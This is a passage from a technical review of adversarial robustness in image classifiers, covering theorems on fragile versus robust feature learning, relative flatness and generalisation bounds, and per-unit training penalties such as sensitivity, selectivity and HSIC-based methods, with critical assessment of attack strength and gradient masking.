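A network can fit the training data almost perfectly using only the strong features or only the weak ones, but only the network that uses the strong features is robust. Li and Li prove that ordinary training leads to the network that uses the weak features, which has nearly perfect accuracy on clean test data and almost none under attack.

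The proof compares how fast the two features grow. Let $A$ and $B$ be the amounts of the strong and the weak feature in a filter. Early in training, each step increases them by amounts proportional to

$$A^2\sum_{\text{strong patches}}\alpha^3 \quad\text{and}\quad B^2\sum_{\text{weak patches}}\beta^3.$$

Li and Li ran a simulation with one strong patch of strength 2 and fifteen weak patches of strength 1. The cubed strengths sum to 8 for the strong patch and 15 for the weak patches, so the weak features grow faster. Their lead widens because a feature's growth depends on the square of how much the network has already learned of it. Once the weak features classify the training images correctly, the gradient almost vanishes, and the strong features stop growing while they are still small.

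Adversarial training changes this in two phases. In Li and Li's version, the attack is a single gradient step, capped at the perturbation budget. At first the network responds so weakly to every feature that this step barely changes the image, and training proceeds much as usual. As the network's response to the weak features grows, so does the attack, until it erases those features from the training images and the response stops growing.

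In the simulation, the attack budget is 1.2, so a full attack can erase a weak patch of strength 1 but can only reduce a strong patch from 2 to 0.8. The strong feature therefore keeps growing, at no less than $0.4^3$ (about 6%) of its unattacked rate, and becomes dominant at around epoch 150 of 1,000. Before that, the network has perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

### Which features come first

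The fragile features grow first in this simulation only because of the particular strengths and activation function chosen. If the strong patch had a strength of 2.5, its sum would be 15.6, slightly more than the 15 for the weak patches, and we would expect the robust feature to grow first. With the original strengths, an activation function that grew with the fourth power near zero would give a sum of 16 for the strong patch and 15 for the weak patches. Under adversarial training, a larger gradient step by the attacker makes the weak features stop growing earlier.

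Li and Li also tracked the order in which networks learn features on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They rebuilt images from the features of an ordinary network and of an adversarially trained one, and measured a new network's accuracy on both kinds of image throughout its training. With ordinary training, accuracy was higher on the images from the ordinary network. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on those images and raised it on the images from the adversarially trained network.

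These measurements fit the theorem but don't cleanly separate robust from non-robust features. Images rebuilt from an ordinary network reproduce every feature that network uses, which may include some robust ones. High accuracy on these images early in training therefore doesn't prove that the new network learned non-robust features first.

The simple rules that a network learns first also aren't necessarily robust. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random sample of the training data. It attributes almost all of a network's early gains in accuracy to a function that resembles a linear classifier. But linear features can be robust, like average brightness in the earlier example, or fragile, like the fine checkerboard.

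*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result about learning order, that SGD favours a misleading shortcut over an exclusive-or rule. Such a shortcut fails on examples where it disagrees with the real rule, but it may still be stable under small perturbations.

A network can be more stable because it has learned less. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) analyses a two-layer network whose units square their inputs, trained by SGD on a new example at each step. As the dimension grows, the network's normalised test error and the normalised sensitivity of its output sum to 1. With few units, the network can be inaccurate but much less sensitive than the target function. Greater accuracy brings greater sensitivity here because the target function is itself sensitive.

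### Small dense components and their removal

A feature can also be mostly robust but contain a small fragile part. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove that ordinary training produces such features and that adversarial training can repair them with only small changes to the weights.

Their inputs are sparse combinations of $d$ directions $M_1,\dots,M_d$, all at right angles:

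$$x = \sum_j z_j M_j + \text{noise}.$$

Only about $k$ of the values $z_j$ are non-zero in each input, where $k < \sqrt d$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the $z_j$, with weights of similar size. The noise can have a larger norm than the signal, in which case a linear classifier has poor accuracy even on clean data.

The network has one hidden layer of paired ReLU units with fixed output weights. Each unit responds only when its input exceeds a threshold, which removes much of the noise. The thresholds grow on a fixed schedule during training, while gradient descent adjusts the hidden weights.

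Unlike the units in *Feature Averaging*, many of these units specialise. If a unit's random starting weights happen to align slightly better with one direction than with the others, training widens that lead. But the unit also picks up a little of every other direction. If all the label weights are 1, a typical specialised unit ends up with weights of roughly

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} M_{j'}.$$

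Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a dense mixture. They prove that the trained network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy against $\ell_2$ perturbations slightly shorter than $1/\sqrt k$. More data and longer training don't improve robust accuracy, so overfitting can't be why it is low.

Suppose there are a million directions and 400 are active in each input, with values of $+0.05$ or $-0.05$. The input then has length 1, and the sum that determines the label typically has a magnitude of about 1. Suppose also that the network has one unit per direction, and ignore what the thresholds subtract from active units. Each unit has a weight of 1 on its own direction and 0.0004 on every other. On a clean input, the small weights together contribute about 0.0004, less than 1% of the unit's main signal of 0.05.

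An attacker can shift the input by a length of 0.00625, spread evenly over the million directions and aimed against the label. The small weights turn this into a change of 0.0025 in each unit. All 400 active units change in the same direction, so the score changes by 1, which is enough to cancel it. Without the small weights, the same perturbation would change the score by only 0.0025. An attacker could still cancel the pure units' score by changing only the 400 active directions, but the perturbation would need a length of 0.05, eight times as long.

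The dense mixture builds up because the label is the sign of the same weighted sum that defines the dense direction. The dense direction agrees with the label in every training example, so each gradient step adds a little of that direction to the weights. Ordinary training doesn't remove the mixture because it has almost no effect on clean inputs. Even a network that starts with pure features will accumulate dense mixtures if ordinary training continues.

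This may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. The dense direction depends on the data and not on a network's random starting weights, so the same perturbation fools every network trained in this way. The attack in Li and Li's theorem doesn't depend on the trained network either.

Allen-Zhu and Li then continue training on attacked inputs. They prove that the network reaches nearly perfect robust accuracy while the total change in its weights is tiny relative to their size. Training against a one-step gradient attack is enough to make the network robust to every perturbation within the budget.

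Real networks don't always gain so much from training against one-step attacks. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that training against the fast gradient sign method made networks very resistant to that attack, but their features were still not very robust. Mądry and colleagues found similar overfitting to one-step attacks at large perturbation budgets.

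Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while most units' weight vectors kept roughly the same direction. Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.8 as an example of a high correlation between the old and new weights, but at that value the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is still 60% of the new vector's length. In the theorem, the correlation approaches 1. The experiments support the idea that adversarial training modifies existing features, but not that the modification is always small.

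Allen-Zhu and Li state as a general principle that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones. In Li and Li's model, it does make new robust features grow. The results differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from a trained network, while Li and Li start from random weights. The data also matter, because ordinary training in Li and Li's model barely learns the robust features. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) draws on the dense-mixture account to argue that clean training can improve adversarial training.

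### How far the theorems apply

Allen-Zhu and Li, Li and Li, and *Feature Averaging* prove their explanations of fragile features only for two-layer networks on synthetic data. In all three papers, gradient descent trains the hidden layer while the output weights stay fixed.

| Theorem | Synthetic data | Ordinary training | What makes the network robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Averaging* | Separate clusters | Units learn averages of centres | Cluster labels |
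| Li and Li | Strong and weak patches | Weak features dominate | Adversarial training |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Sparse sums of directions | Units gain dense mixtures | Adversarial training |

The proofs also assume extreme sizes. *Feature Averaging* requires $d$ to be at least on the order of $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters. This condition is probably much stricter than necessary, because the paper's simulation produced averaged units with only 3,072 input values. The evidence for deep networks and photographs is experimental, and Li and Li list both deep networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as future work.

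### Feature robustness and flat minima

In all three theorems, ordinary training gives nearly perfect accuracy on new clean examples from the same task, so fragile features need not harm this kind of generalisation. Terzi and colleagues instead tested transfer to other tasks. A different kind of stability may matter more for clean data.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, split a network at one layer and write it as $f(x)=g(w\phi(x))$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of the layer's $m$ features, $w$ is the matrix of weights that multiplies them, and $g$ is the rest of the network. They perturb the features directly, without changing the input, by replacing $\phi(x)$ with

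$$\phi_{\alpha A}(x)=\phi(x)+\alpha A\phi(x).$$

$A$ is a matrix that never lengthens a vector, so the features move by at most $\alpha$ times their own length. For a loss $\ell$, the network is feature robust for $A$, up to a size $\delta$ and with tolerance $\epsilon$ (here a limit on the loss, not an attack budget), if

$$\Big|\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big[\ell\big(g(w\phi_{\alpha A}(x_i)),\,y(\phi_{\alpha A}(x_i))\big)-\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\big]\Big|\le\epsilon$$

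for every $\alpha$ between 0 and $\delta$. $S$ is the training set, and $y(\cdot)$ gives the correct label for a list of feature values. To relate this to generalisation, Petzka and colleagues average the change in loss over many random matrices $A$.

Perturbing the features in this way has the same effect as perturbing the weights, because

$$w\big(\phi(x)+A\phi(x)\big)=(w+wA)\,\phi(x).$$

If a weight is 2 and a feature is 3, raising either by 10% changes their product from 6 to 6.6. So if the correct labels stay the same, feature robustness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. A minimum where the loss rises little is called flat.

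The usual measures of flatness use the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, is the sum of its diagonal entries and is large where the loss curves steeply. But doubling a layer's outputs and halving the next layer's weights multiplies this trace by four without changing what the network computes. Petzka and colleagues correct for this by including the size of the weights. If $w$ has a single row, their relative flatness is

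$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

Halving $w$ divides $\|w\|^2$ by four, so $\kappa$ stays the same. With several rows $w_s$, the measure is $\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$, where $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives for rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter minimum.

They prove that, at a local minimum of the training loss, the average rise in loss is at most about

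$$\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\,\kappa$$

for small $\delta$, provided that the labels are locally constant. This means that small changes to the features of a training example don't change its correct label. The idea of an adversarial example depends on the same kind of assumption about inputs.

### Average perturbations are weaker than attacks

Petzka and colleagues' result concerns average perturbations, which usually raise the loss far less than the worst perturbation of the same size. Suppose a network has a single output, fits every training example exactly and uses squared error as its loss. If the features move by a distance $r$ in a random direction, the loss rises on average by $r^2\|w\|^2/m$. In the worst direction it rises by $r^2\|w\|^2$, which is $m$ times as much. With $m=512$ features, $r=1$ and $\|w\|=1$, the average rise is about 0.002 and the worst is 1.

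An attack on the input can do even more damage. Feature robustness covers only small changes to the features, but Guo and colleagues found that a small change to the image can move the features a long way in an ordinary network. A network can therefore be very flat with respect to one layer's weights and still be easy to attack, because the earlier layers amplify small changes to the image.

### The generalisation bound and representative data

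The generalisation gap is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Petzka and colleagues place a small cloud of points around each training example in feature space and split the gap in two:

$$\text{gap}=\text{representativeness}+\text{feature robustness}.$$

The first term is the average loss on new data minus the average loss over the clouds around the training examples. The second is the average loss over the clouds minus the average loss on the training examples themselves. If the clouds represent new data well, the first term is close to zero and feature robustness accounts for nearly all of the generalisation gap.

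This equation is true for clouds of any size, so it explains nothing by itself. If the clouds shrink to single points, the feature robustness term disappears and representativeness equals the entire gap. Flatness is informative only if clouds small enough for the $\kappa$ formula are also large enough to cover the new data. For example, a network trained only on daylight photographs of animals could be perfectly flat around every training example and still fail on night-time photographs.

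To turn the equation into a bound, Petzka and colleagues use results on how well a sample can describe an unknown smooth distribution. With probability $1-\Delta$ over training sets, and ignoring smaller terms, the gap is at most about

$$|S|^{-\frac{2}{4+m}}\Big(\frac{\kappa}{2m}+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\Big),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the distribution of the features and the largest possible loss. The factor in front shows how much a larger training set helps. The table gives its value for 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the number of examples needed to reduce it to 0.5.

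| Features in the layer | Factor for 50,000 examples | Examples needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 128 |
| 100 | 0.81 | $4.5\times10^{15}$ |
| 512 | 0.96 | $4.6\times10^{77}$ |

For a layer of 512 features, 50,000 examples lower the bound by only 4%. The bound has to cover every smooth distribution, so it is of little practical use for layers of ordinary width. Petzka and colleagues acknowledge this and expect real data to be much more representative than the worst case, but nobody can calculate representativeness exactly without knowing the true distribution.

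They tested the theory on synthetic data with two clusters per class in feature space. They estimated representativeness from the training data and added it to the flatness term. The sum was close to the true generalisation gap, although it is no longer a guaranteed bound because representativeness is only estimated. They then moved the classes closer together, so that small changes to the features were more likely to change the correct label. The correlation between flatness and the generalisation gap weakened and then disappeared, as the theory predicts.

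The evidence from real images is correlational. Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights, learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, and obtained 110 different minima. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than four alternatives did, including the trace of the Hessian and the size of the weights. Relative flatness is therefore a useful predictor for that network, but the training settings could have affected both flatness and the gap. *FAM* (2023) uses relative flatness as a penalty during training.

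The theory is more general than the theorems about fragile features, because it doesn't require a two-layer network or a particular synthetic data set. But it assumes that training has reached a local minimum, and the loss of an ordinary classifier often doesn't have one. Once a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss gets every training example right, scaling up its last layer's weights always lowers the loss further, unless a penalty keeps the weights small.

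## Training networks so that single units are stable

Petzka and colleagues' flatness measure describes how a whole layer responds to an average perturbation. Other researchers train networks with loss terms that act on individual units. These terms limit how much the network's answer relies on a unit, how far an attack can move the unit's activation, or which classes the unit responds to. Many of these networks were also trained adversarially, which may explain most of their robustness. Several of the results without adversarial training depend on attacks that probably missed damaging perturbations.

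### Relying less on any one unit

Suri and Evans rank the units of the second-to-last layer by $\Delta$, the smallest change made directly to a unit that flips the classification. To attack through a chosen unit, they first calculate what the network's output would be if that unit alone changed by $\Delta$. They then search for a perturbed image that produces this output. They can repeat the search for the $k$ most sensitive units and count the attack as successful if any search works.

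On ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $4/255$, attacking only the most sensitive unit of a ResNet-50 succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% for PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of $8/255$, attacking one unit of an ordinary VGG-19 succeeded only 34.1% of the time, but attacking four units raised the success rate to 74.9%, and attacking sixteen raised it to 99.9%, the same as PGD.

These results don't prove that one unit controls the answer. The goal of the search is to match the network's output, not the unit's value. Because the ten class scores are weighted sums of 512 units, many different changes to the layer produce the same scores, and a search can succeed by changing other units. This would explain why Suri and Evans also found adversarial examples when they targeted units that barely vary over the data set.

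They then tried to train a network in which no unit is very sensitive. Raising the smallest $\Delta$ directly doesn't work, because the network can do this by inflating its class scores or shrinking its weights. Instead, they penalise two quantities for each unit $j$. For an image of class $y$ with a rival class $\hat y$, unit values $z_j$ and weights $w_{j,l}$ to each class $l$, these are

$$a_j=\frac{1}{|Y|-1}\sum_{l\ne y}|w_{j,y}-w_{j,l}|\quad\text{and}\quad b_j=\left|\frac{z_j\,(w_{j,y}-w_{j,\hat y})}{\sum_i z_i}\right|,$$

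where $|Y|$ is the number of classes. The first is large if the unit's weight to the correct class differs a lot from its other weights. The second is large if the unit contributes a lot to the lead over the rival. The added loss is

$$\lambda_1\cdot(\text{average of the } k \text{ largest } a_j)+\lambda_2\cdot(\text{average of the } k \text{ largest } b_j).$$

It adds little computation to ordinary training because it needs no attacked images. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates (lower is better) in percent for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with attack budgets of 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$.

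| Training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_2$, PGD | $\ell_2$, 16 units | $\ell_\infty$, PGD | $\ell_\infty$, 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.7 | 34.8 | 31.8 | 71.2 | 66.7 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 78.3 | 34.4 | 33.1 | 50.7 | 47.9 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 92.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 66.9 |

The 16-unit attack succeeded against the penalised network 66.9% of the time. PGD missed many of these perturbations with the same budget of 100 steps and 20 restarts, so testing with PGD alone makes the penalty seem to match $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training without any real loss of clean accuracy. PGD was always the stronger attack against the adversarially trained networks.

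The likely cause is gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail because the gradient of a network's loss doesn't point towards the perturbations that would fool it. Suri and Evans also found that adversarial examples made for an ordinary network often fooled the penalised one. They suspect this is because the two networks have similar decision boundaries, but gradient masking would also produce this result, since an attack made on another network doesn't need the masked gradient. The penalised network may still be more robust than an ordinary one, but 66.9% is only a lower limit on how often an attacker could fool it.

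### Keeping the most movable units still

Zhang and colleagues work on how far an attack moves a unit. Their method, Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing, has three steps.

1. Attack an ordinary network with PGD to get pairs of clean and perturbed images, $x$ and $x'$.
2. In each selected layer, choose the 10% of units whose outputs change most.
3. Fine-tune those layers with the adversarial training loss plus a penalty on the chosen units.

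If $F_l^m$ is the output of unit $m$ in layer $l$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{l}\;\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{chosen}}\frac{1}{\dim F_l^m}\,\big\|F_l^m(x)-F_l^m(x')\big\|_1 .$$

Each term is the absolute change in one channel, averaged over its positions. The experiments with a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 used $\lambda = 5$ and the last six convolutional layers. Other runs applied the penalty to all units, or to a random 10%. The table gives percentage accuracy at a budget of $8/255$. NAttack is an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients.

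| Training | Clean | PGD | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 37.4 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, penalty on most movable 10% | 86.0 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial, penalty on all units | 85.2 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, penalty on random 10% | 83.5 | 35.5 | 43.3 |

Adversarial training alone raised accuracy under PGD by 37.3 percentage points, and the penalty on the most movable units added another 2.2. Across six attacks, the penalty added between 1.4 and 2.7 points. Two of the six don't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement. But PGD ran for only ten steps, and a longer attack would probably lower all the PGD accuracies. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 13.0%, and its clean accuracy from 63.4% to 64.0%.

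Zhang and colleagues chose the units once, from the ordinary network. Choosing them again after every epoch made almost no difference (39.4% under PGD instead of 39.6%), although one might expect the most movable units to change as the network trains.

### Switching fragile units off

Suri and Evans first tried removing the most sensitive units, which would be simpler than retraining them, but this failed. Removing the 20% of units with the lowest average $\Delta$ reduced clean accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing almost half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

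They regard this as evidence against the account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network that stops using non-robust features should lose accuracy but become more robust. I don't think it is, because $\Delta$ measures reliance, and a network can rely just as heavily on a robust unit.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test, because they chose units by how far an attack moved them. They multiplied the outputs of the 10% of units that moved most by a factor $\beta$, without retraining. In a comparison network, they did the same to an equal number of other units. At $\beta=0.95$, the two networks had similar clean accuracy, but the first was more robust. When $\beta$ fell to about 0.7, the first network could no longer classify even clean images, while the comparison network still could. The units that attacks move most therefore also carry much of the signal the network uses on clean images,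 as we would expect if they compute useful but non-robust features.

This is a reason to correct such units instead of silencing them. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) adds such a correction to adversarial training. The method separates a layer's activations into robust and non-robust ones, then adjusts the non-robust ones to recover useful information. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes strengthening some activations and weakening others.

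### Units that respond to one class or to many

A unit can also be more or less specialised. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, define a unit's class selectivity as

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average output for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

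The training loss was the usual loss minus $\alpha$ times the average selectivity across every layer except the last, so a positive $\alpha$ makes units more selective and a negative $\alpha$ makes them less so. The main experiments used a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, with 20 networks for each value of $\alpha$. None of these networks had adversarial training.

Lower selectivity improved accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and changes in brightness. Average accuracy rose from 13.5% with no selectivity term to 17% at $\alpha=-2$, with gains on all 15 kinds of corruption. A ResNet-50 improved on 14 of the 15, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 improved on 14 of 19.

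Adversarial attacks had the opposite effect. As the perturbations grew, networks with higher selectivity lost accuracy more slowly than networks with lower selectivity. At very small perturbations, differences in clean accuracy hid this pattern, because high selectivity tends to lower clean accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos explain the difference by how consistently an attacker can move the units. In a network with high selectivity, a unit may be easy to move on some images and hard on others. In a network with low selectivity, how easily a unit moves varies less from image to image. Perturbations also change the early layers of such a network in more independent directions, which gives an attacker more options. Random corruption doesn't target these directions, so having more of them does less harm.

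The attacks were weak, though. PGD had a nominal budget of $16/255$ but a step size of only 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then even 40 steps, the number used in the analysis of directions, can change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about $1/255$. The fast gradient sign method could make larger changes, but it takes only one step. Leavitt and Morcos also checked for gradient masking by generating adversarial examples on a network trained without the selectivity term and testing the other networks on them. The more selective networks still did better against strong perturbations. The direction of the effect therefore seems believable for small perturbations, but the experiments don't show that selective networks would withstand a full attack at $16/255$.

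After excluding units that had stopped responding altogether, Leavitt and Morcos found that adversarial training itself made units more selective, and that stronger adversarial training had a larger effect. The number of dead units also grew. Similarly, Suri and Evans found that adversarial training set more activations to zero than ordinary training did, whereas their own penalty left almost every unit active.

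These findings raise a doubt about the sensitivity penalty. The penalty spreads the decision over many units, but adversarial training, the most reliable defence among these methods, seems to lead to fewer, more specialised active units. The two methods aren't exact opposites, because selectivity describes what a unit responds to, while the penalty mainly concerns how the last layer uses the unit.

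### Filtering channels by their information about the label

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, combine an information penalty on whole layers with a filter on single channels. Their loss is

$$L_{CE}+\alpha\sum_l I(X;T_l)-\beta\sum_l I(Y;T_l),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss and $T_l$ is the output of layer $l$. Mutual information is hard to estimate, so they replace it with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). This measures how far examples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. They then score each channel in the last convolutional layer by its dependence on the label and set the lowest 5% to zero.

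The table gives accuracy for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with ten steps of PGD at $8/255$. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 0.1% |
| Filter only | 89.4% | 0.2% |
| Information terms only | 92.0% | 12.4% |
| Information terms and filter | 91.5% | 35.9% |
| PGD adversarial training | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| PGD adversarial training with IB-RAR | 76.2% | 45.1% |
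| TRADES | 73.4% | 43.9% |
| TRADES with IB-RAR | 80.6% | 44.1% |
| MART | 73.5% | 44.6% |
| MART with IB-RAR | 80.5% | 44.3% |

Without adversarial training, the filter, which removes the least informative 5% of channels, had no effect on the accuracy of an ordinary network but almost tripled that of a network trained with the information terms. It is hard to see why removing so few channels should matter so much. The result also depends on the architecture, since a ResNet-18 with the same filter and information terms reached only 5.4% accuracy under PGD.

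The filter has no obvious way to separate robust channels from fragile ones, because Xu and colleagues calculate the dependence on clean images. A useful non-robust feature is informative about the label on clean images, so it would pass the filter. When they calculated the information terms on attacked images instead, the network did as well or better against PGD but worse against other attacks. Scoring channels one at a time can also remove a channel that is informative only in combination with others, as in the exclusive-or example.

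Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows their method and increases their whole loss, not just the classification loss. This attack was more effective against the network without adversarial training, so the 35.9% in the table overstates that network's robustness to an informed attacker. They acknowledge that information penalties alone can't match adversarial training.

With adversarial training, robust accuracy changed by between −0.3 and 2.6 percentage points. Clean accuracy improved more, by about 7 points for TRADES and MART, while accuracy under PGD stayed nearly the same. But the baselines were rather weak, so better tuning might have produced some of the same improvement. The adversarially trained VGG-16 of Zhang and colleagues, which also saw clean images during training, had 85.1% clean accuracy.

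Another result suggests that the Carlini-Wagner attack didn't work properly. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 75.1% clean accuracy, this normally strong attack lowered accuracy only to 74.1%, while PGD lowered it to 45.2%.

### Splitting a layer into salient and non-salient units

Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *H-SPLID*, divide the units of the second-to-last layer into a salient group, which the classifier uses, and a non-salient group, which it ignores. If $Z_s$ and $Z_n$ are the outputs of the two groups, the full loss is

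$$\lambda_{ce}L_{ce}+\lambda_s L_s+\lambda_n L_n+\rho_s\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_s)+\rho_n\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_n).$$

$L_{ce}$ is the classification loss. $L_s$ pulls the salient outputs of each image towards the average for its class, and $L_n$ pulls the non-salient outputs towards the average over all images. The HSIC terms penalize unnecessary detail about the image in the salient units and information about the label in the non-salient units.

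Training alternates between updating the network and dividing the units. For unit $i$, let $T_i$ be the sum of its squared deviations from its overall mean, and $V_i$ the sum of its squared deviations from its class means. The unit's score is

$$\beta_i=\frac{\lambda_n T_i}{\lambda_s V_i+\lambda_n T_i},$$

and units with a score above 0.5 end up in the salient group. This is the same as requiring $V_i/T_i$ to be below $\lambda_n/\lambda_s$. For example, if $\lambda_s$ is four times $\lambda_n$, a unit is salient when less than a quarter of its variance lies within classes.

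Like the filter in IB-RAR, this rule uses only clean data and can score a fragile feature above a robust one. In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, 19% of the strong feature's variance lies within classes, compared with 10% for the average of the weak features. The average therefore gets the higher score, even though a small $\ell_\infty$ attack reverses the average. This kind of separation should protect mainly against perturbations of irrelevant content, such as the background.

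An experiment with pairs of digits shows this protection. The label was the left digit, and the attacker could change the right one without limit. Accuracy under PGD fell from 96.9% to 31.8% for an ordinary network, but only from 97.1% to 87.5% for H-SPLID. The non-salient units alone classified 8.6% of the images correctly, which is about chance.

Miklautz and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the output can move. For small perturbations, the average change is at most proportional to

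$$\sqrt{s}\cdot\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_s),$$

where $s$ is the number of salient units. If HSIC stays the same, using a quarter as many units halves the bound. The constant of proportionality depends on the earlier layers' Lipschitz constant, which can be very large, and the theorem assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve cut off at a fixed radius. It supports the choice of loss terms but doesn't guarantee a useful level of robustness for real images.

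For photographs, the network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras, without adversarial training. The attacks could change the whole image by up to $2/255$. HBaR is an earlier method that penalises HSIC without dividing the units.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 34.2% | 20.9% |
| Weight decay | 94.3% | 40.7% | 29.3% |
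| HBaR | 97.1% | 41.9% | 25.2% |
| H-SPLID | 97.9% | 58.9% | 48.8% |

This is a large improvement with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the task has only four classes and the budget is a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In a separate comparison under PGD, the classification loss alone gave 35.3%. Adding only the terms that separate the units raised this to 44.1%, adding only the HSIC terms gave 45.9%, and the full loss gave 58.4%.

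The PGD attack was certainly too weak. Its step size was about $4/255$, twice the budget, so each step pushed almost every pixel value to an edge of the allowed range and could not make finer adjustments. When the attack was limited to a small block of the background, accuracy for the network with weight decay rose from 43.9% to 76.9% as the budget rose from $25/255$ to $255/255$. An attack that works properly could not produce this result, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot rise.

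The AutoAttack results are more reliable, but Miklautz and colleagues used the version for networks with random components. That version omits the only attack in the standard set that doesn't use gradients, and this attack would be a useful check for gradient masking.

### Perturbing the whole layer instead

Latent adversarial training applies the attack to a hidden layer during training. If $\phi(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the rest of the network, it looks for weights that solve

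$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(\phi(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The formula differs from that of ordinary adversarial training only in where the perturbation enters. It does not list sensitive units, and the attacker can divide the budget among all units. The search can also take less compute, because each step needs gradients only through $g$.

The attacker in this formula perturbs the layer's outputs directly, not the image. Some of these perturbations don't correspond to any small change in an image, so training may protect against changes that can't happen. A small change in an image may also move the layer's outputs by much more than $\epsilon$. Suri and Evans make a similar criticism of earlier work on hidden perturbations, some of which places no limit on the corresponding change in the input. The scale problem applies here too, so $\epsilon$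 has to be set relative to the size of the layer's outputs.

We can compare the whole-layer approach directly with the sensitivity penalty in the second-to-last layer. Let $d_j$ be the difference between unit $j$'s weights to the correct class and to its rival. Erasing the correct class's lead of $m$ takes a change of $m/|d_j|$ if only unit $j$ changes, but a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of only $m/\|d\|_2$ if the whole layer can change.

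Suppose one network's decision depends on a single unit with a value of 10 and a weight difference of 1. Another uses 100 units, each with a value of 1 and a weight difference of 0.1. Both have a lead of 10.

| | One unit | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed in a single unit | 10 | 100 |
| $\ell_2$ perturbation needed across the layer | 10 | 10 |
| Largest $a_j$ (two classes) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Largest $b_j$ | 1 | 0.001 |

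The second network scores much better on Suri and Evans's measures, but its layer as a whole is no harder to perturb. That layer can be a rotation of the first network's layer, and then exactly the same image perturbations fool both networks. A penalty on reliance can therefore fall by a factor of a thousand without any gain in robustness. Latent adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget would treat the two networks equally.

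No experiment in this section trains a per-unit method and a whole-layer method to the same robust accuracy and then compares their clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues came closest, finding that a penalty on the most movable 10% of units gave better clean and robust accuracy than a penalty on all units. But they give only one value of $\lambda$ for CIFAR-10, and the penalty on all units has ten times as many terms, so it might have done just as well with a smaller $\lambda$. H-SPLID also beat HBaR on both measures, which suggests that dividing the units can help, but neither network was very robust.

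### Stable units as a result of adversarial training

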